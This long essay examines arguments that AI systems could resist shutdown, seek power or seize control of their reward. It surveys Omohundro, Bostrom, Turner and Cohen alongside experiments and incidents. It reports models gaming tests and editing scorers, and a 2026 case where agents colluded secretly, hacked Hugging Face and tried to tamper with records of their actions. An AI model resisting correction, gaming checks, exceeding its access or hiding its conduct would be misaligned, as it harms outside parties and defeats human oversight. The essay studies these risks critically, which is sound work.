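*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a capable enough machine would try to stop people from unplugging it, even if its objective were harmless. This would undermine the usual assumption that people can unplug a machine that misbehaves. The paper's example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". The robot would resist even without a fear of death, because it can't win games once it is unplugged. If it foresees being unplugged and chooses plans by how many games they win, it will prefer plans that keep it running.

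Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate goals would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, thinking better and gaining resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies this to a machine that only calculates digits of π. The machine can always calculate another digit, so it always benefits from getting more hardware and from removing anyone who might take that hardware away.

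Wiener's bottle factory shows when a program would prevent its own shutdown. Suppose the control program maximises the number of bottles made over ten years, at a million a year. After one year the owner sees the unsold stock and reaches for the off switch. If he succeeds, the total is one million. If the program stops him, it can reach ten million, so stopping him is the better plan as long as doing so reduces output by fewer than nine million bottles. A program that counted only this week's bottles would gain nothing from preventing a shutdown next month. The program must also know about the switch, be able to stop the owner from using it, and have nothing else in its objective that outweighs the nine million bottles.

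The last requirement is the most disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together.

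This is a good objection to the general thesis, but it is weaker against a system whose objective leaves out the things that hold Thorstad back. Even including them may not prevent a takeover if the objective just adds up gains and penalties. Suppose the designers subtract a billion bottles from the program's score if it takes control away from people. If taking control would let it make two billion more bottles, its score would still be higher, so it would take control. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment *rapid swamping*, and he reasonably asks why anyone should expect developers to build and deploy a system with such an objective.

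### Counting the objectives that favour staying on

Omohundro and Bostrom used examples to show that many objectives reward staying in operation. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Their model, a *Markov decision process*, has a finite number of states and actions that lead from one state to another. An objective gives each state a reward, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible.

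Imagine a robot that can go left or right. On the left is a charger where staff will switch it off for good. On the right is a corridor to a storeroom, a workshop and a garden, and the robot can stay in any of them for ever. If only its long-run average reward counts, only where it ends up matters. Suppose the four possible endings are scored 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The charger gets the 4 in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and the robot does best by going right in the other 18. With 99 places on the right instead of three, going right would be best in 99 per cent of the orders.

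The proof works by swapping scores. If an objective makes the charger best, exchanging the charger's score with the storeroom's makes the storeroom best instead. Every objective that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so objectives that favour shutdown can never be a majority. Turner and colleagues call the set of all shuffled versions of an objective its *orbit*. Their theorems hold when the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. "Most" then means that, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

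They also define the power that a state gives an agent:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over objectives of (best achievable value from s − reward at s)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step from now counts compared with the same reward now. The definition subtracts the reward at s because the agent is already there and cannot affect it. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the charger has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has 3/4. With n rooms to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1).

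Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If we keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the scoring with arbitrary objectives, most of these objectives still make it best to avoid dying immediately, because dying leaves the player with one reachable outcome instead of thousands.

More power is not always the better choice, though. In one environment they describe, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is twice as likely to be optimal because gaining the extra power requires a detour. They warn that trained systems rarely act optimally and seldom see the whole state of the world, and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

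### What the count leaves out

The answer depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a sealed network of states in which the agent does something harmless such as counting sheep. If ten Dreamland rooms also replace the robot's charger, 10 of the 13 endings lie in Dreamland, so 77 per cent of the preference orders favour going there. If robots really would go there, telling them about Dreamland would solve the problem. More plausibly, a sensible robot would value the ten rooms alike because they are much the same, and then the number of states on each side of the fork would predict little about what it will do.

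Thorstad's other main objection is that people do not choose objectives by shuffling scores. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A shuffled version of his values would rank the robbery higher, but that doesn't show he could easily have had those values, and listing more crimes would not make it more likely. Similarly, training is supposed to select some objectives over others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but expect it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

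In the theorems, power means the ability to achieve goals, which an agent could use to save whales as easily as to dominate people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep options open but argues that disempowering humans could close some, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the view that power is a convergent goal in several senses, but concedes that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power in any of these senses, so the tendency doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

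These objections weaken the theorems as a forecast about an unknown AI system, but they matter less when we know the objective. A program that maximises bottles over ten years has a reason to avoid both the charger and Dreamland, however many rooms Dreamland has, because there are no bottles in either place. We don't need to count the alternatives for an objective like that. We still don't know whether training would produce a system that pursues such an objective single-mindedly.

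### Would a machine protect its objective?

If people could change a machine's objective whenever they liked, they would not need to switch the machine off. Omohundro argued that almost all systems would resist such changes. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reply that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to its ends, but not to keep those ends.

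They describe Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. So, on their account, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic answered that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and his co-authors hold that an agent that abandons a goal cannot fail at it while it still has the goal, because the failure comes later, when the agent no longer has it. The critic replied that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take a necessary means to its goal, whether or not it later counts as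 having failed.

Other commenters traced the disagreement to two ways of valuing the future. Write V₀ for the agent's present objective, Vₜ for whatever objective it has at time t, and sₜ for the state of the world then. An agent might maximise either of these:

Σ V₀(sₜ)  or  Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Suppose a machine makes ten paper clips today. Tomorrow it will make ten more, unless it changes its objective to cakes overnight, in which case it will make ten cakes. An agent that maximises the sum of V₀, its original objective, scores 20 if it keeps that objective and 10 if it changes, so it won't change. An agent that maximises the sum of Vₜ, the objective it has at the time, scores 20 either way. The second agent may not be any safer, because, as one commenter noted, it would want to give itself an objective that is very easy to satisfy.

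Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals. He claims only that rationality alone doesn't forbid giving them up. That may be right, but it offers little reassurance about a system trained to maximise a long-run total, because such a system already judges future outcomes by its current objective. A designer could perhaps avoid this by making the system unsure of its objective, which would give it a reason to let people switch it off. This is the idea behind the "off-switch game".

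### Taking over the source of the reward

In reinforcement learning, people give a system a numerical reward, and the system learns to get more of it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this leaves an ambiguity that more data may not remove.

In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. From the agent's perspective, the reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. These are normally equal, but the agent could test which one matters by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward would then be 1, whatever the box displayed, and the agent would learn that only the number the camera sees matters. Engineers might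 intend the reward to stand for the state of the world, but no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is the reward signal itself.

The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its world works.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning under uncertainty, and acts on them rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal that its designers intended over the goal of receiving the signal.
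- Testing which goal is right costs little.
- With enough kinds of action available, the agent can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including taking control of its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

A system that took control of its camera might just keep a sheet of paper in front of the lens, which would not by itself be a catastrophe. But to keep its reward high for as long as possible, it must also guard against people removing the paper and accidents that might break the camera. No defence is perfect, so more energy and materials would always make its reward slightly more secure, and people need those too. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently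 advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

The assumption about bias is especially open to doubt. Training might produce systems that pursue the things people reward rather than the reward signal itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems, has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. If he is right, the argument fails for them, though it could still apply to an agent that explicitly plans for future reward. The assumption about available actions also fails for simple systems, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out, but it is much less clear that it fails for an agent with internet access.

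An agent's design can also change its incentives. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues work out when an agent benefits from interfering with its reward process and describe designs that remove the incentive to do so. Cohen and colleagues also discuss remedies, such as making an agent short-sighted or having it imitate people, but have concerns about each.

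### A sudden route and a slow one

In all these arguments a single system becomes able to defeat the people who would correct it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a slower route in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, but less so at getting what they can't. A police force that uses it to reduce complaints might start by preventing crime. Later, the cheapest way to reduce complaints further might be to hide failures or discourage people from complaining. If companies, courts and governments all change in this way, people may gradually lose the ability to steer society, even though every institution reports good figures. (Christiano also described systems that seek influence and take control during a crisis, so a slow loss of control could end in a sudden one.)

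*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason why people might not be able to reverse the drift. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do that work, institutions need people less, and people lose much of their bargaining power. Suppose firms that leave their decisions to AI start with a tenth of the economy and grow 5 per cent a year faster than the rest. They would have half of it after 45 years and nine-tenths after 90, even though nobody decided to hand it over.

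The two routes need different premises.

| Premise | Sudden route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives leave out or misjudge something important | Needed | Needed |
| One system, or several acting together, can overpower everyone else | Needed | Not needed |
| A system plans far ahead and has reason to resist correction | Needed | Not needed |
| Institutions come to depend much less on people | Not needed | Needed |
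| People fail for many years to agree on a correction | Not needed | Needed |

Thorstad's objections therefore do not apply to the slow route, which does not require any machine to seek power. But anyone who expects a slow catastrophe must explain why people would put up with it for decades. One reason is competition, since a firm that gives decisions back to people may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Another is that people may miss the problem, because the figures that would reveal it are the ones the systems are improving. However, people have corrected slow and profitable harms before. Countries phased out leaded petrol, although it took from the 1970s until 2021. This was possible because lead in the blood is easy to measure and because governments and voters still had the power to overrule the companies that sold the petrol.

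## What have experiments and working systems shown?

Researchers cannot run an experiment on the catastrophe itself, so they have tested parts of the argument, chiefly the claim that optimising an imperfect objective harder makes results worse. They have also recorded what AI systems do in tests and in commercial use. When a system does harm, its score on its objective helps to show why. A high score means the objective was wrong, and a low score means the system failed to learn it.

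### Small agents in simulated worlds

By this test, the CoastRunners boat that circled for checkpoints had a wrong objective, but the case is weak evidence about powerful systems because the boat's AI could not have known that anything was wrong. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by an organisation that tests advanced AI models, the AI had no general knowledge of what the objects represented or how people meant the game to be played.

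In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and judged the agents by a "true" reward not used in training. The agents worked in simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, and insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies put the wrong weight on a consideration, such as how often cars change lanes. Others replaced one quantity with another, or measured only part of the road. The researchers made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, though all the agents were tiny by today's standards.

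With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell. In four of those five it fell suddenly, because at a certain size the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one of these cases, the agents controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward was for short commutes, and the proxy was for a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to join by slowing the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped their own cars on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 100 km/h and a joining car would slow everybody to 90. If that car stays stopped instead, the average speed is about 95, so the proxy reward is higher when one commuter is left stuck.

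A sudden change is hard to prepare for because it is hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller agents. Pan and colleagues tried to detect misbehaviour without using the true reward, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Each of the three detectors they report scored under 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

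However, two of the five failures depend on whose values count as true. In the diabetes simulation, larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost of treatment to a poorer patient. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a reason to. Many people would prefer the larger agent in both cases.

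In most cases the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, and agents still gamed some of those proxies. But the motorway example, the most striking one, was the only case with a negative correlation, and agents did not game proxies that correlated very highly with the true reward. The experiments therefore support the third step of the argument, that a search for high scores leads to outcomes where the proxy and the values diverge, but they also show that some proxies are good enough for the agents tested. They provide no evidence for the fourth step, on large and irreversible effects, because the agents could not affect anything outside a simulator.

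### Measuring over-optimisation in language models

Also in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured over-optimisation in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Tracing how quality changes as optimisation gets stronger would have required far more human ratings than they could afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they therefore used a reward model, which they called the *gold* model, in place of human judgement. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

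The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. Using each smaller model as a proxy, they optimised a language model's answers against it, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

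They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers drawn. These formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first and β how fast the benefit wears off, and each method has its own values for both. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second also rises and falls, but bends more gently as d grows. It probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

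Larger proxies were safer to optimise because β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, roughly in line with its logarithm. For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score from best-of-n then peaks at about 150 answers, with a gain of one standard deviation, and the whole gain is lost by about 24 million answers. If a better proxy halves β, the peak moves to about 24 million answers, with a gain of two standard deviations.

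Enlarging the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimisation, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is more reassuring than the motorway result, though it rests on only two sizes. A penalty on KL divergence did no better than stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

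Best-of-n gives unusually clear evidence of a wrong objective. It leaves the language model unchanged, so there is no learned goal that could differ from the objective, and the fault is entirely in the proxy.

The evidence for catastrophe is much weaker. The worst result in these experiments was a bad answer. The researchers write that the β term implies an unlimited loss as optimisation continues, but this extrapolates a fitted curve well beyond the data. The theorems on tails show that some kinds of error can lead to such a loss and others cannot. The gold model is also a stand-in for human raters, so the experiment cannot capture any difference between the ratings people give and what they want. In another experiment, such a difference allowed a robot hand trained on human feedback to learn to look as though it were grasping a ball.

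The 2022 experiments found no clean rule for how much extra feedback helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, let best-of-N choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. They also proved a limit on the gain under a simplified model, roughly

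largest gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is how much the quality of answers varies, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The smaller of K and log(pM) limits the gain. Once K exceeds log(pM), the feedback can't support further gains, and more optimisation mostly risks exploiting the proxy's errors. If p is one in a hundred, K reaches that threshold at about 15 answers with 600 comparisons and at about 8,000 answers with 300,000 comparisons. The rule also implies that the gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. If the gain is proportional to √log M, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons takes about 130 billion comparisons.

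For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak scores and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so those data hardly distinguish the two. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better when the labels were free of noise. Growth in proportion to M fitted badly throughout. Aouad and colleagues used no human ratings and trained no language model against the proxies. Their theory assumes that quality follows a normal distribution. It limits how much optimisation can improve quality, but doesn't predict how far quality falls after the peak.

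### Frontier models that game their tests

By 2025, language models could write and run their own code as agents, which gave them many more ways to raise a score. METR found models from several developers altering the tests, copying stored answers or otherwise exploiting faults in the scoring. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. The program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

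METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, the version of the report with full tables, gives o3's reward-hacking rates on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks.

| Tasks | Runs with gaming | All runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST, whole set | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench, whole set | 39 | 128 | 30.4% |
| RE-Bench: speed up a program for a graphics chip | 6 | 24 | 25.0% |
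| RE-Bench: build software that solves coding contests | 12 | 28 | 42.9% |
| RE-Bench: speed up a model-training script | 21 | 21 | 100.0% |

o3 exploited loopholes more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR thinks this may be because o3 could read the entire scoring function in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder, and the surrounding software differed. The true rates may be higher, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught. A single overall rate would mean little because the rate depends so much on whether the model can see a loophole.

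Unlike the boat's AI, o3 could often recognise what it was doing. After it had planned to copy the stored answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried different instructions for the training-script task, with 20 runs of each. With the original wording, o3 planned to game the task in 80 per cent of runs. The rate was also 80 per cent when METR asked it not to cheat, 70 per cent when METR asked it not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. When METR added a story about scientists who needed the program for Alzheimer's research, the rate was 70 per cent. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

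These cases are harder to classify than the boat. METR points out that a model earns no reward on its tests. METR's explanation is that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating raised the reward, and carried the habit over to similar tasks. On this account, the training objective was wrong because it rewarded cheating, and it produced a model that pursues a high score even when the user's instruction rules out the method. An observer who saw only the test would instead conclude that the model had learned its objective badly.

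How readily a model learns to game a flawed objective depends partly on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless their instructions told them to look for some. OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS models much more readily applied what they learned about exploits on one problem to others.

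METR considered the cheating it saw in 2025 "relatively benign" because the models described their methods openly and the resulting programs failed in obvious ways. Some errors of this kind have reached released models without doing much harm. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention them, and OpenAI trained further models on their output, so several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively. Developers failed to notice the misspecification before it spread, though it resulted only in some odd prose.

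A year after the o3 report, gaming had become common enough to make METR's measurements of model ability unreliable. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored cheating (METR, 2026).

| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
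|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards those runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the lowest of the three figures puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

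A time horizon is a proxy for ability, so this is Goodhart's law at work on a safety test. It matters for the argument because people who plan their control of a system need to know what it can do. METR judged from other evidence that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, and it found the openness of the cheating reassuring. If OpenAI could catch this, it could probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might worry *more* if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The reasoning is sound, but it means that neither frequent cheating nor rare cheating proves a model safe. (OpenAI had the right to approve the text before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

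### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' conduct. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

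Many of the agents had tasks that a fault in the test had made impossible, so they could pass only by cheating. The investigators judge that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents believed that the scorer checked how they had reached each answer, and this belief drove much of what they did. OpenAI had not built that check, so a much simpler cheat would have worked.

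This is the closest observed case to the prediction by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that an agent would set out to control the source of its reward, but it does not match fully. Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the others, which would be unexpected if each simply maximised its own score. The agents also recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks, so they were not following their instructions exactly. They may have been doing something that training had rewarded, such as passing the scorer by whatever means. A commenter on a Planned Obsolescence post suggested the simplest explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it.

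The investigators did not have enough evidence to determine whether the training objective was at fault. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that outside researchers would need to run all the models involved, search the training data for similar incidents, and if possible retrain without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. The existing account is also limited because the investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records, and their data left out a small part of the activity.

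One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, called the incident "a major warning shot". It is the first evidence of systems that were trying to pass a test doing real harm to an outside company, cooperating on a scale their developer hadn't planned for, and trying to tamper with the records of their own actions. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that tighter security alone will not prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. But the activity died down once many of the agents' runs had ended, and nothing in the investigators' main findings suggests that people had lost the ability to stop them. The incident supports the claim that instrumental goals can appear in practice, but for a catastrophe, the systems would also have to overcome people who were trying to stop them, which didn't happen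 here.

### An optimiser of human attention

Social media companies have run optimisers on large populations for years. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. Critics had long argued that such systems feed people divisive material they do not want. The evidence was ambiguous because users choose which accounts to follow. Studies of YouTube, for example, found that people often reached extreme channels through outside links and their own subscriptions.

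Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, designed an audit to separate the effect of Twitter's algorithm from users' own choices. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan and hostile each one was. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

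The table gives the effect of the algorithm compared with the chronological list, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger that tweets expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Anxiety that tweets expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness that tweets expressed | +0.22 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
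| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet the algorithm chose would be angrier than about 68 per cent of those in the chronological list. The effect on readers' opinions of their opponents is much smaller, and the survey recorded it straight after each tweet, so it may not last. Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because they reasoned that pleasant feelings bring users back.

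Experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one, so the algorithm was succeeding by the company's measure. But by their own account, users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. This suggests that the system had learned its objective well but the objective was wrong. It is also the best evidence here that misspecification affects ordinary people through a system in everyday use. The result fits the slow route to catastrophe, in which institutions improve measurable figures by sacrificing what they can't measure.

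The audit is far from showing a catastrophe, or even lasting harm to society. It covered one platform for about two weeks and relied on paid survey participants. It found moderate shifts, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, full optimisation drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. One likely reason for the difference is that Twitter's algorithm could only choose among tweets that people had already written, which is a weak kind of optimisation. Another is that users could leave or switch to the chronological list. The damage was also visible to outside researchers, who could measure it with a browser extension and a survey.

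Milli and colleagues also tested a possible fix by building a third list for each user from the collected tweets that the user said they valued most. This list contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking. But it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, so a platform that optimised hard for stated preferences could create a new problem of the same kind.

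## Does the argument survive machines that understand what people mean?

If machines understand what people mean, people may no longer have to reduce their values to a crude formula, and the five-step argument loses much of its starting point. Twitter's ranking algorithm worked from predicted clicks and replies, but a user can now ask a language model for posts she will be glad to have read, and the model can usually make sense of the request. If someone asks a current model how to get an elderly mother out of a burning building, it will suggest calling the fire brigade without being told to rule out explosives.

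Matthew Barnett develops this objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which is directed at researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares. He distinguishes specifying human values from getting a system to act on them. For him, specifying them means producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. Barnett argues that MIRI expected both tasks to be hard. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant. He concludes that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate specification, and that MIRI should therefore expect alignment to be easier than it had thought.

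This claim is stronger than saying that GPT-4 understands morality, because a system could understand people perfectly and still lie to them or refuse to answer. GPT-4 gives its judgements when prompted, so a program could have it judge each outcome and use the answers as a score. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He rejects the reply that only better-than-human judgement would be safe, because he reads Yudkowsky's essay on the burning building as requiring only the judgements that its reader would make.

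A year later, Barnett restated his point more broadly, writing that AI safety theorists around 2015 commonly expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would then pursue rigidly to its logical extreme. But language models usually carry out an instruction the way the user meant it. If a system does not follow its objective literally, errors in the objective's wording matter much less.

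### What the earlier writers claimed

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. In a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024, he explains that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much people would have to put into a machine's goals. The device in the essay's story isn't an AI and takes no instructions in English, so its user has to define the goal as his mother's distance from the centre of the building.

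The older texts support part of each side's account. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might fit people's intentions poorly. Barnett quotes Soares's view that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice and said the first difficulty was that the apprentice's objective left out other things he cared about. These are worries about specification, as Barnett says. But MIRI's 2017 research agenda also stated that even if a system is clever enough to work out the intended goals, people must still build it to pursue them. The agenda pointed out that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not turn against contraception.

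MIRI's researchers therefore did expect both tasks to be hard, and language models have made one of them easier. Part of the difficulty they expected came from timing. In *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger argued that programmers must write a machine's goal before the machine can understand a word like "friendly". Once it understands, he argued, it already has a goal and no reason to swap it for the one they meant. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to master language only just before they matched people in general ability, too late to help. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect models as good at language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Because these models came early, developers can use a model's understanding of human values while they are still shaping its goals.

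### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Barnett's critics answered that acting on human values had always been the hard part. Their main reason is that training a system to do a task well tends to correct its false beliefs but not its bad goals. A system needs true beliefs about chemistry to be good at it, but it can be an excellent chemist with cruel goals. Others objected that developers decide what training penalises, and can penalise cruelty as easily as a mistake. That is true of cruelty they can recognise, but a system that behaves well because it expects a reward gets the same marks as one with good values, so the marks do not distinguish them.

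Evidence from after Barnett's essay shows that a model can understand what people want and still do something else. Both o3 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could recognise that they were not doing what people had asked for. Barnett's claim was about what models *usually* do, and it still holds for most requests. The exceptions matter because they seem to occur where training has rewarded a high score, and developers use that kind of training to make models more capable.

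Barnett's proposed score also has a weakness. One commenter compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a person and asking them, which nobody considers a solution to alignment. Others replied that a model, unlike a person on the phone, can check every step of a plan. Either adviser is useful to someone who already has a few sensible plans. But both are much less reliable when a machine has searched millions of plans for the one the adviser rates highest, because the search selects for the adviser's mistakes.

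### Objectives written in prose

AI companies now write much of what they want from their models in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies mostly on the model's judgement, gives reasons for its requests, and has a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic also asks Claude in it to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, in case training has given the model bad values without anyone noticing.

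A sentence such as "avoid needless damage" covers vases, rivers and thousands of things that no programmer would think to list. But people cannot install a sentence in a model's goals just by writing it down. They have to train the model to follow it, typically in these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a request.
2. A second model, which has read the document, judges which answer follows it best.
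3. Developers turn these judgements into a numerical reward, often by training a reward model to predict them.
4. Further training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

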